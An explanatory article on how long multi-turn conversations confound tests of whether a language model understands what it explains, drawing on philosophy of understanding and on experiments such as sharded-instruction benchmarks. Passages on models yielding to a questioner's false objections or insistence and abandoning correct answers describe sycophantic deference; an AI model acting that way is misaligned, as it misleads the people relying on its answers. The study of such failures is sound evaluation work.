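# Multi-turn conversation degradation as a confound in interrogating language models

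## What follow-up questioning is meant to show, and how a long conversation can spoil it

Multi-turn degradation is the drop in a language model's performance when it handles the same content over several turns of a conversation instead of one. A turn is one message from the questioner and the model's reply. The drop matters to anyone who asks follow-up questions to find out whether a model understands something it has just explained. This questioning takes several turns, and a model may answer badly near the end because it never understood the subject or because the conversation has grown long and tangled.

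Follow-up questions are needed because a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that when a human expert explains fluently why a solution works, listeners have long assumed that the expert understands the causes behind it. Language models also use the right terminology and describe the mechanism confidently, but it is an open question whether they have anything like comprehension of what they write. If thousands of textbooks cover a topic, a model could produce a good explanation of it by recitation alone.

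Universities have the same worry about students, and one old remedy is the oral exam. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) write that oral exams are appealing because the examiner can ask for the reasoning behind an answer and can clear up an ambiguous answer with a follow-up question.

### What the questions test

Philosophers have tried to say what someone who understands can do that someone who has memorised the right sentences cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a view, held by Catherine Elgin among others, that people who understand can apply what they grasp to new cases and draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Woodward (1997), writing about scientific explanation, similarly requires that an explanation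 help answer "what if things had been different" questions.

Alison Hills divides the ability more finely, into six conditions for understanding why something is so, which are listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. A person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, put it in their own words, infer the result from the reason, and supply the reason when given the result. They must also be able to do the last two for a related reason and result. A fluent explanation from a model shows that it can put an explanation in its own words. It may also seem to show that the model can infer the result from the reason and supply the reason for the result, but a model can copy these steps too wherever its training text pairs the two. The related cases are harder to fake because the questioner can pick one that textbooks have not worked through.

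Shallow understanding means being able to state an explanation but not to apply it, vary it or draw its consequences. A probe is a follow-up question that tests the understanding behind an explanation. Not every philosopher agrees that understanding consists in such abilities. Christoph Kelp, for example, imagines an omniscient being that understands everything and never draws an inference. But an examiner can judge only by answers, and answers can at least reveal abilities.

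Automated interrogations use the same kinds of probes. In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o questioned other models by asking for the rationale of a step, changing the conditions of a problem, or requesting further facts. *$S^3$-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants on scientific topics, has a separate category of questions about mechanism, so that repeating definitions is not enough. *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) starts from a benchmark question and has one model examine another for up to five rounds to find out whether the first answer was mere recall of the benchmark.

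### What the model receives at each turn

The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, although a chat feels like talking to someone who remembers how it began. Each time the questioner sends a message, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies, with the new message at the end. The model processes all of this as one long input and writes the next reply.

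Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" by default and tells them to send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI describes its requests in the same terms. Both companies can also store the conversation so developers don't have to resend it, but with OpenAI's stored chains, the earlier messages still enter the model as input and the developer still pays for them.

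So a model has no private record of what it said earlier against which to check the history. Anthropic's guide tells developers that they may write the earlier replies themselves. When Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced the earlier replies in some conversations with unrelated filler of the same length, GPT-5.2 in one case apologised for its "unrelated garbage text". For an experimenter this is very convenient. History editing means changing or removing earlier messages and rerunning the conversation to see what the change does. The most drastic edit is to remove everything and ask in a fresh context, a new conversation with no earlier messages in it. (A new chat in a consumer app qualifies only if the app does not carry over notes from earlier chats.)

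In long conversations, the software may summarise or cut early turns to stay within the model's input limit, so the model does not always receive the whole history. Many current models also reason in hidden text before they reply, and on OpenAI's interface only some models can receive that reasoning again at later turns. A model asked at turn five why it gave a certain answer at turn three may therefore have the answer in its input but not the reasoning that led to it. If so, it must make up a new justification.

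A probe for a fresh context must also be self-contained, meaning that the model can answer it without the rest of the conversation. A question such as "And if it were twice as far away?" is not. Most follow-ups in ordinary chats would need rewording, since Huang and colleagues classed only 36.4% of user turns in real conversations as self-contained. *Explain-Query-Test* (2025), which turns a model's explanation of a concept into multiple-choice questions, includes this requirement in its prompt and forbids phrases such as "according to the text".

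### Why depth and length rise together

Lancaster University's *Confound* (2019), an entry in a psychology glossary, roughly defines a confound as a situation where a result has two or more explanations, usually because the study failed to control some other variable. In an interrogation, the uncontrolled variable is the number of turns. A questioner naturally begins with the general account, then asks why, and only then alters the case, so the hardest question comes when the conversation is longest. If the model fails at turn six, the transcript alone can't show whether the depth of the question or the length of the conversation caused the failure.

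The length of a conversation may lower a model's performance. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites an average drop of 39% across 15 models when a task moves from one turn to several, and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still finds a loss, whether or not the model is given retrieved documents. In a test of whether a model understands the tides, length looks like an auxiliary factor, something that lowers performance without being part of the ability tested.

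The design of the published interrogations creates this problem. In Yu and colleagues' procedure, every reply is added to the conversation history that the examined model uses for its next answer. Their score gives later rounds less weight (in a five-round dialogue, the fifth counts a little under half as much as the first), which reduces the effect of late failures but doesn't identify their cause. Kim and colleagues report that models did better on follow-ups when they had answered the original question correctly. This may be because models that understood the problem got both right, but a wrong first answer also stays in the history and can make the follow-up answer worse. The comparison cannot separate these two effects.

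### A model explains the tides

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses the tides to distinguish knowledge from understanding, in an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but will want to keep asking until it is clear how gravity produces them.

Suppose a model explains at turn one that the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on its centre, so the ocean bulges towards the Moon. At turn two it correctly explains the second bulge, on the far side. At turn three the questioner asks what would happen to the lunar tide if the Moon were twice as far away, and the model answers that it would fall to one quarter. At turn four the questioner uses that figure to ask how the Sun's tide would compare, and the model answers that it would be nearly twice as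 large. At turn five the questioner asks whether that is right, and the model defends it.

The right answer at turn three is one eighth. Gravity falls with the square of distance, and that is where the quarter comes from. A tide, however, comes from the difference in pull across the Earth, and doubling the distance shrinks this difference in two ways. The pull as a whole drops to a quarter. The Earth's radius also becomes half as large a fraction of the distance, which halves the unevenness of what pull remains. In symbols, let $M$ be the Moon's mass, $r$ its distance, $R$ the Earth's radius and $G$ the gravitational constant. The pull on each kilogram is $GM/(r-R)^2$ at the near side and $GM/r^2$ at the centre, and when $R$ is much smaller than $r$ the difference is about

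$$\frac{2GMR}{r^3}.$$

NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, gives the same cube law.

The error then affects later answers. Ocean Motion's *Tide-Generating Forces Background* puts the Sun's tidal pull at about 46% of the Moon's. The Sun's tide is therefore nearly twice the Moon's if the lunar tide is one quarter of its current strength, and nearly four times the Moon's if it is one eighth. A questioner who asked only which tide was larger would miss the error, because the Sun's is larger in both cases. A grader who marked every turn separately would count three failures, although the model may have made only one mistake and then divided correctly.

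An answer of "one eighth" would not have settled the matter either. Ocean Motion states that doubling the distance cuts the force to one eighth, and the textbook chapter *11.1 Tidal Forces* says that "a few other factors" make the distance "cubed rather than squared", without naming the factors. A model could repeat either statement. A better question varies something the memorised law leaves out, such as the planet's width. If the planet were twice as wide, at the same distance from the same Moon, the tidal force at its surface would double, which does not follow from the cube law alone.

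What happened at turn five has at least four possible explanations. The first is that the model never understood the mechanism. On this reading, it recited its explanation, and it answers any question about gravity and distance with the most familiar law on the subject.

The model may instead have made a one-time error. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so one that answers "one eighth" in nine runs out of ten will occasionally answer "one quarter". Whichever answer it gives stays in the conversation history and, right or wrong, can steer its later answers, which is called anchoring on own answers. Huang and colleagues had a second model check 729 GPT-5.2 replies from real conversations, and it flagged 27 that carried over a false fact from an earlier reply.

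The model may instead have lost track of earlier information. Its answer at turn five needs to draw on the remark at turn one that the tide depends on a difference in pull, but several replies about bulges and the Sun now separate the two. Context dilution is the weakening of relevant information as other text accumulates around it.

The remaining possible influence is the questioner, who at turn four repeated "a quarter" as if it were agreed. A model that tends to go along with its user may have given in to that. Designers of student exams face a similar problem. After reviewing transcripts from a trial of their automated examiner, Challen and Zilles saw a need to ensure that the grading credited only the student's ideas, not the interviewer's.

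These readings predict different things once the experimenter starts changing the conversation.

| Reading | Self-contained probe on doubled distance, fresh context | Change to the history that mends turn five |
|---|---|---|
| Never grasped the mechanism | Mostly "one quarter" again, and "one ninth" for three times the distance | Supplying "one eighth" at turn three, but the next new case goes wrong |
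| Slipped and built on the slip | Mostly "one eighth" | Correcting or removing the model's answer at turn three |
| Lost the thread | Mostly "one eighth" | Shortening the history or restating the mechanism, with "one quarter" left in |
| Gave way to the questioner | Mostly "one eighth" | Rewording the questioner's messages so that they endorse no figure |

The fresh context provides most of the evidence here. Correcting turn three would repair turn five under either of the first two readings, because everything after turn three is arithmetic, so that edit alone provides little evidence about understanding. A probe failure that persists in a fresh context is a residual failure and counts towards the first reading. One run is not enough to establish a residual failure, because a single run can easily go wrong. The readings can also be true together. A model that answers "one eighth" in six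 fresh runs out of ten probably has a weak grasp of the mechanism and will often slip as a result.

How much a fresh context changes a model's answers depends heavily on the model. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. They then contradicted the model over as many as four turns, with growing insistence, until it adopted a false answer. The small open model Llama 3.2 3B adopted a false answer on 300 questions. When asked again, it was right 8% of the time in the same conversation and 89% of the time in a fresh context. Ignorance can hardly explain the difference, since the model had answered all of these questions correctly before the pressure began. Another small model, R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, adopted false answers about as readily but showed no such gap. It was right on all 62 of its questions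 in the same conversation and on 54 of them in a fresh one.

These were plain questions of fact, and answering them is simpler than defending an explanation. A fresh context also removes several things at once, including the pressure and the model's own false answer, and in this experiment the wording of the final question changed too. With the wording held fixed, on 46 cases from a separate run, Llama was right 16 times with the full history and 42 times when the history held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. So the conversation lowered accuracy, but this comparison does not show whether the cause was the questioner's insistence or the model's own earlier false answer.

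## Deciding whether keeping track of the conversation is part of what is tested

When a long conversation causes a model to give a wrong answer, whether the error should count against the model depends on what is being tested. An examiner who wants to know whether a model understands the tides has a reason to disregard the error. A school that wants a model to tutor pupils for an hour at a time has no such reason, because a tutor that gets muddled after six questions is a poor tutor, however well it answers the first one. The examiner therefore has to decide, before asking anything, whether keeping track of the conversation is part of the test.

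### Competence and performance

Linguists have faced a similar decision since 1965, when Noam Chomsky separated competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows how to conjugate "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory runs out. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin, on the other hand, lacks knowledge of the language.

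Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction for language models without the word "knowledge". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers readily suspect that a model passed a test without having the ability, but seldom that it failed despite having it. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure on a test of some ability always means that the ability is missing.

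One of the three kinds of auxiliary factor they describe is task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability being tested. In one comparison, humans beat language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did at least as well as the humans.

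The second kind is limits on computation. A model that must answer at once may fail a problem it can solve by writing out its steps first. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that fills the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favours "jars" after a few internal steps but switches to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

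The third kind is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Small networks trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) can learn a general method and still get new sums wrong, because answers memorised earlier in training interfere with that method.

A long conversation could involve all three. The model has to find a remark from five turns ago, it may have to reply briefly, and an earlier wrong answer may compete with the right one. But under Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, a factor counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability tested. Difficulty with carrying digits lowers scores on a test of long addition, but it isn't auxiliary, because carrying is part of long addition.

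### Asking about grammar and measuring it

The clearest case of an auxiliary demand comes from Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, none fine-tuned for chat, on pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one method, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and had it answer 1 or 2, showing each pair in both orders. In the other, they asked no question and counted a success if the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

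The direct measurement generally gave higher scores. Models from two of the five families, Pythia and OLMo, did little better than guessing when Hu and Frank asked them the question. Someone who had only asked the question would have concluded that these models could not tell good grammar from bad.

Both parts of the criterion apply here. The question format lowered the scores, and answering questions about sentences is a different ability from being sensitive to grammar, since children speak grammatically long before they can explain a rule. The experiment establishes only that the format lowered the scores. Treating the two abilities as separate is a decision about what "knowing grammar" means, and someone testing applicants for a copy-editing job could reasonably decide otherwise, because a copy editor has to say which sentence is wrong.

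Hu and Frank also found that the gap between the two methods tends to shrink as models grow. The trend was only just statistically significant for grammar (p = 0.046) and clearer for predicting words and completing analogies. A demand that greatly lowers one model's score may therefore barely affect another's, so an examiner who attributes a failure to a demand has to measure its effect on the model under test. A result from a one-billion-parameter model is not enough to explain a current model's failure.

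### Why losing the thread might be a failure of understanding

Conversation is a harder case than grammar, because there are serious arguments that keeping track is part of understanding. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom argues that to grasp a claim is to master its role in reasoning: what else it commits one to, what would entitle one to make it, and what it rules out. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things lacks the concept of red, because it doesn't treat "scarlet" as implying "red" or "red" as excluding "green". Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping in which each participant keeps track of the commitments that everyone, including themselves, has taken on.

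If this is right, a model that makes a causal claim and contradicts it four turns later has failed to do what understanding the claim consists of. The length of the conversation would not excuse the failure. Length lowers performance, but it does not meet the second part of the criterion, because keeping track of the conversation is not independent of understanding.

But an engineer with severe amnesia might explain correctly why a bridge needs expansion joints, answer every question about them, and have no memory of the conversation an hour later. Most people would say that the engineer understands expansion joints. A follower of Brandom can agree, because the engineer did keep track of the conversation while it lasted. On this view, understanding requires some tracking, but the theory does not settle how much. A model that keeps its claims consistent within one long answer also does some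 tracking.

Asked the same question the next day, the engineer will give an answer that fits the forgotten one, because the same understanding produces both. Knowing what a claim rules out is often enough to stay consistent, even without remembering having made the claim. Brandom's argument makes a strong case for counting this knowledge as part of understanding a subject, but a much weaker case for counting the memory.

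### Whether an ability must survive questioning

Another argument starts from reliability. Alison Hills's conditions for understanding why something is so are all abilities, and she describes grasping the link between a reason and its result as having that link under one's control. She does not list remembering a conversation among them, but a model that can infer the result from the reason at turn one and not at turn six hardly has the link under control.

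Turn six is also an ordinary point for a conversation to reach. People who receive an explanation ask follow-up questions all the time, whereas Chomsky's speakers get lost in sentences that almost nobody says. If a doctor could explain how two drugs interact but lost track of the explanation whenever a patient asked a few questions, colleagues would say that the doctor only half understood the interaction, not that the doctor understood it perfectly and merely performed badly.

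*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task $q$ as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of success reaches a threshold of reliable solvability, $\delta$, which separates stable ability from lucky guesses. In an interrogation, that probability also depends on the conversation history $h$. $P(q \mid h)$ is the probability of a correct answer after that history, and $P(q \mid \varnothing)$ is the probability in a fresh context. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a model that answers a probe correctly 95% of the time in a fresh context and 60% of the time after six turns reaches the threshold only in the fresh context. Whether it counts as having the capability then depends on which condition matters, and the threshold does not settle that.

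People disagree about whether keeping track of the conversation is part of what is tested, partly because they disagree about whether good performance is understanding or only evidence of it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and is right 83% of the time. The other calculates it from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction, and is right 76% of the time. Someone who equates understanding with good performance will prefer the table, while someone who treats performance only as evidence may prefer the formula, because it contains the relation between time and distance. An examiner who treats a score as evidence can discount it when a known cause has lowered it. An examiner who equates performance with understanding can't do this, and must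 instead specify which performance counts.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a way to say both things. On their account, roughly, a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include how a question is put to the model, and it seems natural to include the earlier conversation too. They distinguish a generic capability from one specific to the setting where people will use the model. Their example is a model with a harmful capability behind a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps the generic capability, which the filter masks, but lacks the specific one. In the same way, a model that answers a probe in a fresh context and fails it at turn six has a generic capability that the conversation masks, but the school looking for a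 tutor needs the specific one.

The reliability argument is therefore right about the tutor, but it doesn't settle the question of understanding. It also needs a realistic threshold for consistency. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns against judging machines by an inflated picture of human competence. Human experts also contradict themselves in long discussions, so requiring perfect consistency over an hour would deny understanding to most of them.

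### The excuse that could cover everything

Harding and Sharadin's phrase "some set of background conditions" may seem too permissive. Each time a model fails, its defender could call the failure a "performance error", blame the conditions, and look for better ones. No test could then show that a model lacks an ability.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that shows why people worry. Webb and colleagues had found that language models do well on letter puzzles in which one string changes and the model must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Because they offered this explanation after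 the failure, a sceptic may suspect that they would have found another if this one had not been available. But the explanation does predict that most of the loss should disappear if the model has a reliable way to count.

Firestone's examples show that excuses of this kind can turn out to be wrong. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers never learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts cannot form the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was much stronger evidence that the competence was missing. Firestone draws the same conclusion about some image-recognition networks from 2018 that could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, humans needed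 six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Poor eyesight, different answer options and images tailored to humans could not explain the difference.

An examiner can safely use the distinction between competence and performance if they name the factor that might excuse a failure before the test and then show its effect independently. Naming it beforehand stops someone defending the model from choosing whichever excuse fits the result. To show its effect, the examiner can first check that the factor lowers scores on questions where the ability is not in doubt, such as easy questions the model always gets right in a fresh context. The examiner then removes the factor from the disputed question and checks whether the model answers correctly. Millière and Rathkopf consider it more direct to look inside the network, but few examiners of a commercial model can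 do that.

Removing the need to keep track of the conversation must not give the answer away. Hu and Frank distinguish making a test purer from making it easier. Replacing a word problem with a bare sum makes an arithmetic test purer because it removes a demand unrelated to arithmetic, whereas using smaller numbers makes the arithmetic easier. If a model loses track of its explanation, a probe that restates the questioner's facts is purer, but one that restates the mechanism and asks for its most obvious consequence may only be easier.

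All of this assumes repeated runs. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because the item may have been ambiguously worded or wrongly graded.

### A rule, and four failures

The examiner first writes down the ability being tested, the system and the conditions. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the same model with outside resources, and a chat product may include software that cuts early turns, so the examiner specifies what the system includes. A failure then counts against the ability unless three things are true: the examiner named the responsible factor before the test, someone who fully had the ability could still fail because of it, and removing it without giving away the answer brings the right answer back.

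Suppose the ability is understanding why sweating cools the body. It does so because sweat takes heat from the skin as it evaporates.

A model may answer wrongly because it has forgotten a detail the questioner gave earlier. For example, the questioner mentions at turn one that a runner is in air as warm as skin and already saturated with water vapour. At turn six the questioner asks whether sweating will cool this runner, and the model says yes. A physiologist who had missed the remark would also say yes, because the detail cannot be inferred from knowledge of physiology. The failure is excusable if the model answers correctly once the question repeats the detail. If it still says yes, it has not grasped that the cooling depends on evaporation. If the software had cut turn one from the model's input, the model did not have the detail when it answered, and the fault is in the product.

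Suppose a model contradicts its own causal claim, explaining at turn two that sweat cools by evaporating and asserting at turn six that it cools just as well when it drips off. Forgetting doesn't excuse this, because anyone who understood sweating, including the amnesiac engineer, would reach the original conclusion again. The only possible excuse is that something earlier in the conversation pushed the model towards the wrong answer. To show this, the examiner must ask two questions in a fresh context, one about dripping sweat and one about whether the two statements can both be true. If the model repeatedly answers both correctly, it understands the matter and failed to apply that understanding in the conversation. Otherwise the contradiction counts fully against it, on both Brandom's view and Chomsky's.

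**Repeating an early slip.** At turn three the model states that a litre of sweat removes about 240,000 joules as it evaporates. The right figure is about 2.4 million. The model uses the wrong figure again at turns four and five. As in the tides example, the three wrong answers count as one failure if correcting the first repairs the other two. On Brandom's account of scorekeeping, repeating the figure is even proper, since people should stand by what they have asserted until they have a reason to withdraw it. A later question may provide that reason. At 240,000 joules a litre, a runner who sheds 800 watts by sweating would have to sweat an implausible 12 litres an hour. If the model works this out and accepts the result, it has made a second mistake.

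**Yielding to a false objection.** If the questioner objects that sweat cools the skin because it is colder than the skin, the model may agree. Weighing a rival cause is part of understanding the real one, so agreeing counts against the model's understanding unless the model rejects the same claim when asked to assess it in a fresh context. If it does reject the claim there, the examiner can try a different false objection, such as that the salt in sweat draws out the heat. A model that accepts this too is probably deferring to the questioner rather than reasoning about sweat.

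Harding and Sharadin count an answer as an attempt at a task only if it changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. They would fix a test of this kind in advance, discard the answers that fail it, and judge the capability by the rest, though they warn that the judgement weakens as the discarded share grows. Discarding answers that merely echo the questioner is sensible if the question is whether the model understands sweating. But the school should keep all those answers in the score, because pupils raise false objections all the time.

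## Measuring what a model loses when a task is spread over several turns

An examiner who wants to blame a failed probe on the conversation has to show that conversation lowers scores even when the model's ability is not in doubt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known measurement of this kind, the average drop of 39% mentioned earlier. How useful that figure is to an examiner depends on exactly what the experiment compared.

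### How to split a task

Laban and colleagues needed tasks that a user could give to a model either all at once or bit by bit, so they took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into shards, short messages that each contain one piece of the information. In one school maths problem, a boy called Jay is preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to get to 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four add, one each, the fight with his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting.

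The answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour once melting is counted. A model that has been given every shard except the one about melting can only divide 60 by 20 and get three hours, which is correct for the shards it has so far, though wrong for the full problem.

Laban and colleagues had a language model do the cutting and rewording under rules they set. The first shard must state the aim, the others must make sense in any order, and together the shards must preserve everything the answer depends on. The researchers then ran each task ten times with the original instruction, ten times with all the shards listed in one message, and ten times with that list shuffled. They dropped a task if its average score with either list was below 80% of its average with the original instruction. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining task. Preparing 100 instructions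 took about three hours of manual work.

The experiment has three main conditions. In FULL, the model receives the original instruction in one message. In CONCAT, it receives the shards as a list in one message. In SHARDED, it receives at most one shard per turn. Comparing FULL with CONCAT shows the effect of the rewording, and comparing CONCAT with SHARDED shows the effect of spreading the same information over several turns.

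In most SHARDED conversations, another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it picks the shard that fits best and rewords it lightly. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can reply with the shard about 20 an hour. Nobody warns the model that the information will arrive in pieces. (When the researchers did add such a warning for GPT-4o, its average score on four of the tasks rose by only about one point.)

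GPT-4o-mini also classifies each of the model's replies as an attempted answer, a question or something else. A separate step extracts and marks any attempted answer. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out. Laban and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and judged about 98% of them valid, so errors by the simulated user can't account for a large drop.

### The average drop of 39%

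The experiment covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Each task had about 100 instructions, and each model attempted each instruction ten times in every condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL on every task. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

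The 39% is a relative loss, averaged over tasks and models. GPT-4.1's maths score fell from 91.7 to 70.7, a loss of 23%, and its summary score fell from 26.5 to 13.3, a loss of 50%. The two percentages count equally in its average. The loss can vary widely between tasks for a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 16% of its score on Python functions and 65% on tool calls.

Scores in CONCAT averaged 95.1% of scores in FULL, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The figure is high partly because Laban and colleagues had already removed the tasks on which rewording lowered scores substantially. It is good evidence that their shards preserve the information, but weaker evidence that rewording a question is harmless in general.

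The scoring favours SHARDED. A model can attempt an answer at every turn and is scored on its best attempt, whereas in FULL it has only one attempt. A lucky early guess therefore counts as a success. The conversation also stops at the first right answer, so the model can't abandon it later. Under interrogation, a model usually has to defend a right answer afterwards, so in this respect the 39% loss understates how much a conversation can reduce performance.

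### Aptitude and unreliability

An average does not show whether a model fails the same instructions every time or different ones on different runs. Laban and colleagues therefore computed two further measures for each instruction. Suppose $N$ runs of one instruction produce the scores $S = \{S_1, \dots, S_N\}$, each between 0 and 100. Average performance $P$, aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ are then

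$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is how far a bad run falls below that.

Aptitude fell by about 16% on average from FULL to SHARDED. Unreliability rose by 112%, from roughly 24 points to 50. For GPT-4.1, the 90th-percentile score fell from 82 to 71, while the 10th-percentile score fell much further, from 68 to 24.

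Laban and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary model that attempts ten instructions ten times each. In FULL, it always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so its average and aptitude are both 90 and its unreliability is 0. In SHARDED, its average falls to 60, which can happen in several ways.

| What the model does in SHARDED | $P$ | $A$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost aptitude: always solves six instructions, never solves four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
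| Lost reliability: solves six instructions in seven runs out of ten, three in six runs out of ten, and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Both: always solves three, solves five in six runs out of ten, and never solves two | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper prints an unreliability of 60 for the mixed case, but its own formula gives 50.)

Suppose the ten instructions are probes and FULL is the fresh context. If the whole loss is in aptitude, the model fails three probes in every conversation that it always answers correctly in a fresh context. Rerunning the conversation does not help the examiner, because the model fails the same three probes each time, just as it would if its understanding were shallow. To find out that the model can answer them, the examiner has to ask them in a fresh context.

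If the whole loss is in reliability, the model fails an average of three of the nine probes it can answer in each conversation. An examiner with a single transcript might conclude that the model does not understand those three points. A second transcript would probably contain failures on different probes, which would strongly suggest that the first conclusion was wrong. However, a model with a patchy grasp of the subject would also produce mixed results.

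In the mixed case, the conversation has no effect on three of the nine probes, makes five succeed or fail by chance, and makes one fail every time. The average of 60 does not describe any single probe, so the examiner has to compare each probe with its own result in a fresh context.

The real models were closest to the mixed case, with most of the loss in reliability. A single failed conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But the small loss of aptitude may understate how much ability the models lost, because on a task scored only as right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100. If a model's success rate falls from ten in ten to two in ten, its aptitude stays the same and the whole fall counts as unreliability.

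High aptitude is also poor evidence of understanding when a model can easily guess the right answer. A model that answers yes-or-no probes at random will almost always be right at least twice in ten runs. This hardly matters for Python functions, because guessing at random won't produce a working one, but it makes aptitude unsuitable for many short probes.

Laban and colleagues tested whether lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more reliable. In FULL, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In SHARDED, making the same change for both GPT-4o and the simulated user cut it only from 41 points to about 30. Even at temperature 0, a model can reply differently to the same input, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. An examiner therefore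 has to repeat the whole conversation several times at any temperature.

### What newer models lose

All 15 models are now old. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) say they discussed concerns about the "dated models" but gave the work one of the conference's two top awards because they considered its method and conclusions still relevant.

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because The Decoder describes the new comparison as one between SHARDED and CONCAT, whereas the 39% is relative to FULL. Relative to CONCAT, the original loss would have been about 36%.

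*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were lower in SHARDED than in FULL by .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest in FULL but dropped more than GPT-5.6 Luna, so the model that does best on complete instructions does not necessarily lose the least.

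Luna's .137 is a difference in points, while the 39% is a percentage from a different experiment, so the two figures don't show that the problem has shrunk by two thirds. GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, and its average gap over the six tasks was about .28 in Laban and colleagues' results but .193 in Li, Li and colleagues'. Li, Li and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, limited the length of replies and scored the last answer instead of the best one. Scoring the last answer should have widened the gap, so something else in the set-up must have narrowed it. It is safer to compare models within their experiment, where Luna's gap is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

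Factual questions are closer to what an examiner asks. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad used 750 questions that require a model to combine several facts, such as who married a man who starred in the television series *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In SHARDED, the user first asks who married someone, then adds that the husband starred in something, and finally names the series. Ten models answered each question five times without documents to consult. F1, a measure of how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, fell from .230 in FULL to .190 in SHARDED, a relative loss of 17%.

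More than half of this loss came from rewording the task. In CONCAT, where the model received all the clues in one message, the score had already fallen by 2.5 points out of 100, to .205. Spreading the clues over several turns lowered it by only another 1.5 points. If an examiner words a self-contained probe differently in the fresh context than in the conversation, a difference in the answers may come from the wording alone.

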